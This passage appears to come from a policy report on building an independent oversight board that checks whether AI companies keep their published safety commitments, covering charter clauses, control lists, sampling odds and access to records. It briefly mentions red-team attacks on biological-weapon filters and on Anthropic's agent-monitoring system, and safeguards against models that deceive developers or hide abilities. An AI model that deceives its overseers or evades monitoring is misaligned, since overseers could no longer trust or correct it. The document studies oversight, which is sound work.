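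A board limited to compliance review could not have objected when Anthropic changed the rule, because the change itself broke no rule. Meta's board faced the same problem in January 2025, when Meta overhauled its content rules without consulting it. A co-chair called the changes a "surprise", according to Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta's Oversight Board to resign in protest*. A coalition of more than 250 campaigners, fact-checkers and other groups urged the members to resign together, arguing that staying would help Meta hide its disregard for human rights. The members stayed and kept ruling on cases.

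A notice period would be the mildest remedy. The company would have to publish a proposed change, say, 60 days before it took effect. Anthropic now has to publish a change only by the day it takes effect. With 60 days' notice, employees, customers and legislators could have argued about the pause pledge while Anthropic could still reconsider. Notice would not stop a determined company, and it would delay useful corrections, though the charter could let changes that strengthen a commitment take effect at once.

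The board could also review the change itself. Before Anthropic dropped the pledge, a board could have asked what evidence the company had about how rivals were likely to behave and whether a narrower exception would have met its concern, and then published an opinion. For this kind of adequacy review, the board would need enough technical knowledge to estimate what protection the public was losing. Companies would probably accept advice on these questions more readily than a veto over their policies.

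A charter would bind the company more tightly if it kept the old commitments in force for every model whose training began before a change. The company could not then delete a test after learning that its new model was likely to fail. Under this rule, Anthropic would have had to honour the pause pledge for models already in training in February 2026, but could have dropped it for later ones.

Freezing a policy also preserves its mistakes. Anthropic lengthened the interval between evaluations to avoid rushed testing, but a freeze would have kept the shorter interval for some models. A company may also promise less from the start if it knows it cannot withdraw a promise quickly.

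Finally, the charter could hold the company to an external standard. In the conversation with Frazier and colleagues, Yoshino criticised the "sponginess" of ethics and preferred the international human rights law that Meta's board applies. *When Constitutional AI Outpaces the Technology* (Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues) likewise recommends that Anthropic tie the undefined ethical terms in Claude's constitution to human rights documents.

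Human rights law could help a board judge whether a chatbot discriminates or suppresses political criticism. It gives much less guidance on a safety framework. The right to life is a good reason to prevent a biological attack, but it doesn't determine how many tests a company should run on a model or how well it should protect the model's weights. For those questions, the board would need technical standards, which the signatories of the White House Accord have only said they will develop.

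An external standard also protects the public only while the company accepts it. According to an expert comment published by the University of Oxford (2026), Claude's 2023 constitution referred to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights but the new one does not, which is regrettable because it leaves out protections such as freedom of religion. If Anthropic had accepted the declaration in a charter that it could not amend alone, rewriting the constitution would not have removed the standard.

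The charter should probably freeze the safety framework for models already in training and require notice and a published opinion for changes that affect later models. A company could still change direction, but it would have to do so openly and could not use the change to excuse an earlier breach.

### One board or several

Meta once hoped that other platforms would join its board. Yoshino told Frazier and colleagues that he had approached people he knew at other companies, but they repeatedly refused. He came to see that rivals regarded the board as Meta's creation, worried about confidentiality, and expected Meta to get the credit if they joined. Some told him that they admired the board's published opinions but saw no reason to pay for what they could read for free.

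Klonick heard another explanation from companies that had considered their own boards. They told her they did not have to create one because their reputations were not suffering as badly as Meta's.

Free riding would be less of a problem for a board that reviewed compliance with safety commitments. YouTube can learn from an opinion about how Meta should treat a particular word or image, but OpenAI could not use a finding that Anthropic had completed its safety tests to show that it had completed its own. A company that wanted an outside body to confirm its record would have to submit to review.

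Confidentiality would be a bigger obstacle, because a shared AI board would see unreleased models and security plans from competing companies. Members and staff working on one company's cases would have to be kept strictly separate from those working on another's.

The case for companies sharing a board is still strong. Schuett and colleagues note that a board with several clients could build more expertise and spread its costs. A shared board could also ease the fear behind Anthropic's decision on pausing. If the board confirmed that rivals were keeping comparable commitments, each company would have less reason to assume that the others were neglecting safety.

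A shared board would work best if the companies made some of the same commitments. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree not to cross certain limits until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour better. Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree* reports that he would base the limits partly on "perplexity", a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. The board could check whether every signatory measured perplexity the same way and stayed within the limit.

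Yoshino thinks that if Meta's board were starting today, many platforms should fund it from the outset. He would still want more than one board, so that no single group held too much authority. The founding board member writing in Just Security would go further and add civil society watchdogs, academic laboratories and user councils alongside oversight boards.

Two or three AI companies could start with a common charter that sets shared rules on membership, complaints and publication, and each could attach a list of its own commitments. Others could join later without having to accept a board that one competitor had designed for itself. If no rival will join at the start, a single company could set up a board alone, but its charter should leave the trust and the members free to work for other companies.

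### A sample jurisdiction clause

The following clause is for a board that reviews one company's safety commitments. A full charter would also need definitions and rules on information, remedies and money.

> (1) The Board may review whether the Company has kept any safety commitment. A safety commitment is a statement, in a document the Company has published or signed, that it will or will not do something to test, secure, use, release or withhold a model. (2) Safety commitments include those about models the Company uses only internally. A commitment in one document remains in force even if another document omits it, unless the Company has expressly withdrawn it. (3) If the Company weakens or withdraws a commitment, the earlier wording continues to apply to every model whose training began before the Company published the change. (4) The Company, its current and former workers and any outside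 evaluator of its models may ask the Board to open a case. The Board may also open a case on its own initiative. (5) The Board may advise on whether a commitment is strong enough, but it may not find a breach on that ground alone. (6) The Board decides whether a matter falls within this clause.

Suppose OpenAI adopted the clause and then skipped an evaluation that its *Preparedness Framework* required for a model it used internally. OpenAI might argue that its newer *Frontier Governance Framework* mostly covers models released to others. Under paragraph 2, the older promise would still count unless OpenAI had expressly withdrawn it, so the board could hear the case.

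In another case, a company promises that outside evaluators will test every model for its ability to carry out cyberattacks. It deletes the promise while a model is in training, then releases the model without the tests. When an evaluator complains, the company replies that evaluators have no right to bring cases and that its policy on the day of release required no outside testing. Both arguments fail under the clause, because paragraph 4 lets the evaluator complain and paragraph 3 keeps the old promise in force for that model.

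The clause would not settle a dispute over a framework's promise of safeguards that "sufficiently reduce" a risk. For example, a company might hire experts to attack the filters that stop its model from helping with biological weapons, and release the model after the experts get through in 4 of 500 attempts. If an employee tells the board that the filters were not sufficient, the company could reply that she is complaining about the strength of its policy, which under paragraph 5 cannot be the sole ground for finding a breach. She could answer that "sufficiently" is part of the promise, so the board has to decide what it means. Both readings fit the clause. The company could have avoided the argument only by stating in its framework, before the test, how many successful attacks were too many.

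## How would the board establish whether a commitment was kept?

When a board accepts a complaint about a missing safeguard, it first has to decide what the relevant sentence in the company's policy requires. It then has to send people who can find out whether the company did it. Homewood and colleagues set out a method for this kind of compliance review, but they wrote it for companies that hire their own reviewers, so a board would have to change some steps.

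### A disputed launch

In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls promises of this form "if-then commitments" and describes them as a key part of safety frameworks. If a model crosses a threshold, then the company must have certain safeguards in place.

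In February 2026, OpenAI released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. In the system card, *GPT-5.3-Codex* (a report on the model's tests and safeguards), OpenAI said this was the first launch it was treating as High in cybersecurity and that it was "activating the associated safeguards". It did so as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold.

Fortune (2026) reported that The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its promise. The group argued that the High rating also required safeguards against misalignment, meant to catch a model that deceives its developers or hides its abilities. OpenAI did not appear to have put these in place before release. The company replied that it needed them only for models that combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently for extended periods. It believed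 GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability but admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous".

In July, Fortune (2026) reported that safety experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had complied with the same safeguard.

### Three ways to check a promise

Homewood and colleagues' cheapest option is to grade compliance with the framework as written. The reviewer marks each promise as passed or failed, or as compliant, partly compliant or noncompliant. Readers can easily match the grades to the company's own words. But a reviewer of the GPT-5.3-Codex launch would have to grade "sufficiently minimized" directly, and two careful reviewers could give opposite answers. OpenAI's staff would also learn little from a failing grade about what to fix.

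The second option is to turn the promise into a list of controls. The company or a firm it hires writes down the objective, meaning the outcome that must hold if the company is keeping its promise. It then lists the controls, which are specific steps that support the objective, and the reviewer tests a random selection of them. Homewood and colleagues give the example of keeping a safety case accurate after a model's release. A safety case is a structured argument that the model's risk is acceptable. Their five controls include naming two employees to monitor the safety case and holding a meeting about it after each release. The reviewer answers yes or no for each control.

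Auditors in finance and technology already check companies against lists of specific controls, so a board could borrow their standards. A list of controls gives staff clearer instructions than a broad promise, but it takes time and money to write, and a rigid list can become outdated as the risks change. A company could also carry out every control and still miss the objective, for example by holding a meeting to review a safety case that nobody has read. At least one control should therefore test whether the safeguard works.

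The third option grades the company's processes on a maturity scale, usually with five levels. Companies often aim for the third level. A company that promised to forecast when models will reach dangerous thresholds would be at the first level if it did little or no forecasting. At the third, it would forecast consistently and managers would use the results. At the fifth, its forecasts would be as good as those of the best human forecasters, and a reviewer could recalculate the accuracy scores.

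A maturity scale can reveal a careless process that has not yet caused a breach. But it is expensive and can lead a company to improve its processes when a single repair would do. A company could reach the third level and still release one model without its safeguards. Homewood and colleagues think these scales probably go beyond what a compliance review needs. A board might use one when advising on a policy, but controls would be better for ruling on a particular launch.

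The company's staff could write the first draft of the list of controls, since they know their systems best. But the board should approve the final version, because the company could omit a step it failed to take.

### Five controls for GPT-5.3-Codex

The objective in this case would be that, on the day of its release, GPT-5.3-Codex had every safeguard the framework required for a model treated as High in cybersecurity. A board could test this with five controls.

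| Control | Evidence | OpenAI fails if |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Staff decided before release whether to treat the model as High | Test results and a dated decision | Staff made the decision after release |
| 2. Staff wrote down before release which safeguards the rating required, with reasons for any exception | Dated memos and drafts of the system card | No record exists, or staff wrote it afterwards |
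| 3. The safeguards against misuse worked on release day | Settings and logs from that day, and test attacks on the monitoring system | A listed safeguard was off or missed obvious attacks |
| 4. The safeguards against misalignment worked on release day, or a valid exception applied | Logs and tests of the safeguards, or tests of the model's autonomy | OpenAI had neither the safeguards nor grounds for an exception |
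| 5. The Safety Advisory Group reviewed the safeguards before leaders approved the release | The group's advice, the leaders' approval and the time of release | Leaders approved the release first |

The Safety Advisory Group in the fifth control is a team of OpenAI's internal safety leaders. OpenAI says that the group judges whether safeguards are sufficient and that the company's leadership then makes the final decision.

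OpenAI passes the first control by its own account. It could argue that the promise never applied, since it had no proof that the model reached the threshold. But it had announced that it was activating the safeguards, and a board could hold it to that announcement. The board would have to be careful, because a company punished for a cautious rating may wait for proof next time.

Dates matter most for the second control. OpenAI explained its reading of the framework in the system card it released with the model. If staff had written down the same reading months earlier, OpenAI could show that it had applied the rule as it understood it. The reading would deserve much less weight if it first appeared after staff learned that a safeguard would not be ready.

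OpenAI's stated protections for the third control included automated monitoring and restricted access to advanced capabilities, according to Fortune's report on the launch (2026). A reviewer would need the company's logs to confirm that these protections were running, and its approval records to check the fifth control.

The case depends on the fourth control. If the Midas Project is right that the High rating was enough to require the misalignment safeguards, OpenAI broke its promise unless it can show that it had them. If OpenAI's reading is right, the answer depends on whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI says it has no robust way to assess that ability, according to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

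A board could not determine compliance from the public record alone. With access to internal records it could go further, but it would first have to choose between the two readings. Under the Midas Project's reading, missing safeguards would be a breach, while under OpenAI's the board would also have to decide who must prove that the exception applied. That burden should fall on the company, because it wrote the rule and holds the test results. If OpenAI then could not show that the model lacked long-range autonomy, the board would find a breach under this reading too. The board should adopt its rule on the burden of proof before it hears any cases, so that no company can say the board invented the rule to find against it.

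### Who would do the fieldwork

A board's part-time members could not examine logs and interview engineers themselves. Homewood and colleagues compare six kinds of firm that could do this. The researchers' ratings for the four kinds most relevant to a board are below.

| | Big Four accounting firms | AI evaluation firms | Security audit firms | Law firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI expertise | Low | High | Low | Low |
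| Risk management expertise | High | Medium | High | Medium |
| Compliance review expertise | High | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Public reputation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Handling of sensitive information | High | Medium | High | Medium |

The researchers also considered consulting firms, which rarely carry out structured compliance reviews, and smaller AI audit firms, which mostly check companies that use AI rather than those that build the most advanced models. The ratings are their own judgments.

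No single firm could test all five controls well. An accounting firm could check the dates and approvals in the first and fifth. A law firm would suit the second, because lawyers are used to interviewing staff and using documents to work out when someone adopted a position. A security firm could test the monitoring and access restrictions in the third, and an evaluation firm such as METR could judge the tests of autonomy in the fourth.

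Homewood and colleagues rated evaluation firms low on compliance reviews because the firms had never done one. Some have since worked inside AI companies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that a METR employee spent three weeks in March 2026 attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents and found several vulnerabilities the company had not known about.

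METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. They could not query the model involved, and they had so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. These investigators have learned how to work on site, but neither assignment was to check whether the company had kept its promises.

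Using several firms costs more and can make it unclear who is responsible when something goes wrong. The board could address this by hiring a lead firm that brings in the others as subcontractors. Accounting firms often work this way already, though Homewood and colleagues are unsure whether these firms would find the AI market large enough to be worth the risk to their reputations.

### How many decisions to check

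Examining a single launch, such as GPT-5.3-Codex, would not show whether a company routinely keeps its promise. The board would also have to look at updates and internal releases, and it might not have time to examine them all.

Suppose a company makes 40 deployment decisions in a year and breaks its policy in 2 of them. The board examines 10 of the decisions at random. The chance that the first breach is outside the sample is 30/40. If it is, the chance that the second is outside too is 29/39. The board therefore has a (30 × 29)/(40 × 39), or about 56%, chance of finding no breaches.

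A larger sample reduces the chance of missing both breaches, but slowly. The chance falls to 24% with 20 decisions and 6% with 30, and the board would have to examine 31 of the 40 to bring it below 5%. Random samples are much better at detecting widespread failure. If the company had broken its policy in 8 of the 40 decisions, a sample of 10 would miss all of them only about 8% of the time. But if the AI model is dangerous, a single breach could matter more than a year of compliance.

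The board could instead concentrate its checks on the decisions where a breach is most likely or would do the most harm, such as releases of models close to a threshold. Suppose it puts 12 of the 40 decisions in this high-risk group. The table gives the chance that the board misses both breaches with 10 checks.

| How the board chooses 10 decisions | Both breaches in the high-risk group | One in each group | Both among the other 28 |
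|---|---|---|---|
| At random from all 40 | 56% | 56% | 56% |
| All 10 from the high-risk group | 2% | 17% | 100% |
| 8 from the high-risk group, 2 from the rest | 9% | 31% | 86% |

Choosing which decisions to examine by risk works very well if the board has guessed correctly where the breaches are. But if the board examines only high-risk decisions, staff who know this can ignore the rules in all the others. A mixed sample, which includes some of those other decisions, gives up a little accuracy to keep some chance of catching these breaches. The board should decide what counts as high-risk and examine every release of a model above a serious threshold.

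These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every breach in the sample. If the reviewer has only an 80% chance of recognising each one, a review of 10 randomly chosen decisions misses both breaches 64% of the time. The figures also assume that the company gave the board a complete list of decisions, since the board cannot sample a decision that is not on the list.

### When to look, and how hard

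A company that can choose when it is reviewed will be tempted to pick a time when its record looks good. Annual reviews prevent this and are standard in many industries. Charnock and colleagues note that Illinois's SB 315 will make large AI developers hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the state's requirements. But staff may behave better when they expect a review, and an annual review could come many months after a launch.

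Homewood and colleagues' other option is a review triggered by an event, such as a planned release or a serious incident. Staff will still prepare for it, but this is useful if they prepare by finishing the tests. However, problems can develop unseen between events. For example, a company might reduce its monitoring after the reviewers leave, which would save money. The Next Web reported in August that OpenAI's newer monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20%.

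Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators work inside the company throughout the year, and regard periodic visits as a temporary substitute. Evaluators would catch more this way, but the arrangement would cost more and take up more of the company's time. A board that could not afford it could combine an annual review with checks before major releases and a few unannounced visits.

The choice of method also depends on the evidence a reviewer can see, so Homewood and colleagues suggest three packages.

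| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Accounting firm | Accounting firm and evaluation firm | Accounting firm and several technical specialists |
| Evidence | High-level documents | Also internal process records and staff interviews | Also daily operations and technical systems |
| Method | Framework as written | Short list of controls | Detailed list of controls |
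| Publication | The fact that a review took place | Overall result; summary shared privately with key groups | Summary; detailed results shared privately with key groups |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

The packages also differ in how much a company must put right before it continues with certain releases.

A minimalist review of GPT-5.3-Codex would be cheap and would expose few secrets. The reviewer could confirm that the Safety Advisory Group existed and that OpenAI claimed to have activated the safeguards, but would have almost no chance of discovering that a safeguard was off. In the more ambitious package, the reviewer could use emails and interviews to find out when OpenAI adopted its reading of the rule. Only the comprehensive package would reliably include tests of the monitoring system and a close examination of the evidence on autonomy.

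Homewood and colleagues think that leading companies could manage either of the first two packages in their first review. A board should not accept the minimalist package, because it would be putting its name to a review that could hardly have found a breach. It could start with the middle package and add technical tests of the few commitments where failure would be most dangerous.

### Promises too vague to break

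Before writing controls, a reviewer needs to know whether the policy contains a definite commitment. Under an earlier version of Anthropic's policy, quoted by Homewood and colleagues, the company "may also solicit external expert input" before making final decisions about its models' capabilities and safeguards. The company would comply even if it consulted no experts. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), outside parties evaluate models "as appropriate", and the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the judgment calls about what the policy means.

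If a board simply marked these promises as kept, its review would be a formality. Homewood and colleagues suggest that reviewers list every promise that needs a clearer definition, and that companies replace optional clauses with if-then wording. For example, if Anthropic promised to consult two outside experts whenever its own evaluators disagreed about whether a model had crossed a threshold, a reviewer could check that promise in an afternoon.

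If-then wording is not enough by itself. OpenAI's promise about High models already has this form, but both halves are unclear. The company and its critics disagreed about which safeguards the rating triggered, and the word "sufficiently" sets no standard for how good they must be. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the High standard "super vague" and said it was unclear what level of assurance would meet it. This is a problem across the industry. Stelling and colleagues found that all twelve companies they studied scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept.

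OpenAI could have avoided most of the dispute with a promise like this one:

> If we treat a model as High in cybersecurity for any reason, including as a precaution, we will not release it until our monitoring system has detected at least 95% of the attacks in a test designed by an outside evaluator.

The 95% figure is only an example. With any fixed number, the reviewer would know what to test and the company would know in advance whether it could release the model.

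The case against such precision is that a company may commit to the wrong number or promise something it cannot measure. Anthropic's first policy required its evaluations to allow for a sixfold safety buffer for further scaling of its models. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this buffer, because it could not predict the buffer confidently with its methods. It had also replaced some placeholder tests with ones it considered better, although the old wording could be read as requiring it to amend the policy first. A strict reviewer might have found a breach in both cases, even though replacing the tests probably improved safety.

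As GovAI explains, Anthropic's first policy specified the protections required at each level of capability. Anthropic now says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations and protections future models will need, and it recommends that developers across the industry provide strong safety arguments instead.

A commitment can be precise without fixing every detail. Anthropic, for example, says its filters against chemical and biological weapons will remain "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers", the system it first used for this purpose. A reviewer could run the same attacks against the old and new filters and compare the results, and Anthropic could still improve the design. Companies could use this kind of minimum standard for many safeguards, as long as they kept the old version for comparison.

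### Wrong findings

A reviewer can wrongly accuse a company or wrongly clear it. Homewood and colleagues draw on audit research to explain why a reviewer might wrongly clear one. Audit firms have a reason to be lenient with large clients they want to keep, and the pressure can be worse for a small firm that gets much of its income from one company. A firm that also sells the company consulting or other services has another reason to be lenient. But companies tend to choose auditors with good reputations, which gives firms a reason to protect theirs. Research has found collusion and fraud less likely at the Big Four than at other audit firms, although the quality of the Big Four's work may depend on the partner in charge.

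If the board chooses and pays the reviewer, the company is no longer the client, and much of the pressure disappears. The board would also control the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use private information, all of which companies can now influence, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). An accounting firm might still hope to win other business from the company, and an evaluation firm may depend on the company for access to future models. No firm should review its own work. METR, for example, should not judge the fourth control for any OpenAI model whose autonomy it tested before release.

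Missing evidence can also lead a board to clear a company wrongly, especially if employees are afraid to speak openly. It can just as easily lead to a wrong accusation. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes to safety frameworks, provides a small example. It changed its coding of a commitment on independent security reviews after matching language was found in a companion document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. A board that read only the main policy could have accused the company of dropping a promise it still made elsewhere.

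The board can best guard against this error by showing the company a draft and giving it a fixed period to produce missing documents or correct mistakes. Charnock and colleagues recommend a similar step for embedded evaluators, who would keep control of the text so that the company could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. The company could publish its objections alongside the decision.

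By finding that compliance cannot be determined, the board avoids wrongly clearing or wrongly faulting a company, but a company could exploit this by keeping poor records. The board should therefore say whether vague wording, a missing record or refused access prevented a decision. If the wording was vague, the board should propose a clearer commitment. If a record was missing, it could tell the company what to keep from then on and treat the same gap in the next review as a breach.

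## What information would the board need, and who could withhold it?

To test the five controls for GPT-5.3-Codex, a board would need dated memos, system logs and approval records, all of which OpenAI holds. A company that doesn't want to share such records can refuse, give a misleading answer, choose which employees a reviewer meets, allow too few days to read the material, or black out the evidence before publication. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have between them done most of these things, sometimes for good reasons.

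### Four layers of information

Homewood and colleagues sort the evidence for a compliance review into four layers: structural information about how a company intends to govern itself, procedural information about how it puts its policies into practice, operational information about what staff do day to day, and technical information about the models and computer systems.

Suppose a company promises to test each model for dangerous abilities, have its safety group review the results, and give the directors the group's advice before release. It also promises to monitor every AI agent that works inside the company. It could break these promises in ways that show up in only one layer.

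| Layer | Examples | A breach the other layers would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, board minutes, signed statements by managers | The directors approved a release at a meeting where nobody presented the safety group's advice |
| Procedural | Internal reports, approval emails, request tickets | The safety group approved the results on Monday, but the testers finished their report on Thursday |
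| Operational | Staff interviews, message threads, watching a process from start to finish | The testers stopped trying to draw out the model's abilities once its score came close to a threshold |
| Technical | Logs, monitoring dashboards, test results, access to the model | The monitoring system skipped one group of servers because of a configuration error |

In the last example, every employee could answer truthfully and still mislead the reviewer, because they all believe that the system covers every agent. In the third example, the paperwork would be complete and the score genuine. A reviewer would have to talk to the testers or read their messages to learn that they had stopped early.

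More revealing information is generally more sensitive. Homewood and colleagues rate organisation charts as low in confidentiality, board minutes and staff interviews as medium, and system logs and test results as high. They also rate internal reports as low, which seems wrong for an AI company, since these reports can include experimental results that a rival would want.

Each layer has practical limits too. Employees who know that outsiders will read their tickets and emails may move awkward discussions to channels that leave no record. Technical tests can require specialists and a lot of computing power. Methods that let outsiders study a model's weights without being able to copy them need further work.

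A board would not need all four layers for every promise. For example, it could check a publication deadline with a calendar. But whenever the documents left serious doubt, it would need the right to look deeper without having to persuade the company that the doubt was reasonable.

### What Meta told its board about cross-check

Meta's Oversight Board cannot compel Meta to answer its questions. In the Trump case of 2021, the board asked Facebook 46 questions, and the company refused to answer seven and answered two only in part. It would not say how the news feed and other features had affected the visibility of Trump's posts, which mattered because the board was judging the danger those posts had created.

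In October 2021 the board published its first transparency reports, which covered its work up to that June. In that period it had asked Facebook 156 questions. The company answered 130 (83%), partly answered 12 (8%) and declined to answer 14 (9%).

These figures don't distinguish misleading answers from honest ones. Facebook's answers about cross-check, the system of extra reviews that shielded prominent users, show why that matters. Facebook did not mention the system when it referred the Trump case to the board, and mentioned it only after the board asked whether Trump's accounts had gone through ordinary moderation. The board then recommended that Facebook explain cross-check to the public and compare its error rate with that of normal moderation. Facebook replied that the system applied to "a small number of decisions" and that the comparison was not feasible.

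In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal published internal documents collected by Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager. The documents showed that cross-check covered about 5.8 million users in 2020. Facebook exempted some of them from penalties and left up posts by others in the program pending a review that might never happen. Employees who examined the system in 2019 had written, "We are not actually doing what we say we do publicly."

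The board demanded an explanation and concluded that Facebook had not been "fully forthcoming". Facebook accepted that its phrase could mislead, but said the number had seemed small compared with the millions of decisions it makes every day. Facebook then asked the board to advise on the whole system, agreed to hand over the leaked documents, and promised to give the board more of the wider context in future cases.

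In its December 2022 opinion, the board found that Meta took more than five days on average to decide what to do about posts from users on the cross-check lists. It also found that cross-check served Meta's business interests more directly than the company had claimed. Meta agreed to carry out 26 of the board's 32 recommendations at least in part.

The board asked the right question in early 2021 but had no way to check the answer. The internal review from 2019 would have let it do so, but the board did not know the review existed and could not have demanded it. A charter for an AI board should therefore require the company to volunteer documents that bear on a case and to correct any answer that turns out to be misleading.

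### OpenAI's four assessors

The closest test of these questions at an AI company began on 16 November 2026. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose staff will work inside OpenAI for a period. On his blog thezvi, Mowshowitz quotes much of the announcement and of Apollo's terms. Transluce published its conditions separately in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

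| Assessor | What it will examine | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a second study of monitoring awaits agreement |
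| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception | Six weeks from early December; a longer study planned for 2027 |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some publication |

The assessors will see material that outsiders normally cannot. According to ITPro, OpenAI listed source code, training data, monitoring systems and versions of models saved at different points in training. Transluce will be able to read raw chains of thought, the step-by-step text a model produces before it answers. These are mostly technical sources, so the assessors could find a fault that nobody at OpenAI knows about.

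OpenAI keeps control over much of the rest. Each member of Transluce's team needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the six weeks, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection". OpenAI will also select which employees Apollo can speak with.

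OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information from its report. The agreement also bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the public will learn nothing from this study about the models that outsiders have no other way to test. But OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete report, and Transluce can take disputes about access or redactions directly to the committee. An outside oversight board would also want to receive complete reports and hear such disputes directly, so that it could judge whether a redaction had changed a report's meaning.

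Apollo's terms are better in that OpenAI may not remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. But they are also more restrictive, because Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that a monitoring system had been off for a weekend, Apollo could look for the gap in the logs and publish what it found there. Without access to those logs, it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report that OpenAI had refused to confirm something and how this limited its conclusions, but not what the engineer had said.

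There is a reasonable case for some such rule, because engineers can be wrong about systems they don't run, and a published rumour could do real damage. But asking the company to confirm a story reveals that somebody has talked. A board could get the same protection against rumours by requiring a second source, such as a document or another employee, instead of the company's consent.

### "Employee-like access"

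On 12 September, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a report by NPR, quotes several people who think the November agreements fall well short of that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack, the messaging service where staff discuss their work. She also said that only two of the four assessors seemed really able to talk to employees.

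The missing Slack access matters a great deal for compliance because message threads are dated and people write them before they know anyone will investigate. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, threads might show whether staff had always read the framework as OpenAI now does. Without them, a reviewer depends on interviews months later, when employees may remember events in a way that suits the company.

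OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

The agreements fall short of what Altman promised, though both sides describe them accurately. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. An employee also stays longer than six weeks and can talk to colleagues in person. OpenAI's better defence is that depth of access can matter more than breadth. METR will be able to study saved versions of a model from the company's largest reinforcement learning run. It would learn more from these about how the model came to misbehave than from a year of reading Slack.

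The defence is weaker for a body that has to follow the evidence. In October, METR proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour that would have covered internal incidents. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed study was "less expansive". Mowshowitz welcomes the four studies as a first step, but none of them is a compliance review, which would be an oversight board's entire job.

### Six days at OpenAI

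METR had already experienced limited access when it investigated the Hugging Face attack. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI at first gave the three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, two days on site. It later invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

The three investigators had six days, or at most 18 working days between them. Apollo's team of six will have roughly 500 working days over four months if they all work full time. Because the investigators had so little time for so much material, they left much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote afterwards that the agents' outputs were often wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand.

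The investigation still told the public much more than OpenAI's first statements had. But the investigators could not have been confident that they had found everything important. A company could use the same arrangement to look open while making a thorough review impossible, for example by handing over a million documents and ending access two days later.

A board will probably need AI agents to search large collections of records, because no human team could read them all. People should check everything the agents flag and a random sample of what the agents dismiss as irrelevant. The board should also be able to go back to the records after writing a first draft, since reviewers often realize which document they need only when they try to write down what happened.

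### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had much more time at Anthropic. It worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), with access to data on training and computing power, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff. It studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR changed its mind several times during the assessment about what might slow progress down, whereas a team with six days would have had to publish its first impression.

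METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so the public could not see it. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions. It could also disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

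Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster and so increase the danger METR was worried about. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

His argument strongly supports keeping the details from competitors. But METR reports that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very unsure how to put it together. The redactions therefore cover the part of the analysis where a second expert might disagree. A board could reduce the problem by having another independent specialist read the unredacted evidence and publish a short opinion on whether it supports the conclusion.

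A companion study, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), shows how much a confidential document can add. METR compared the published August Risk Report with a private version and other internal data. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

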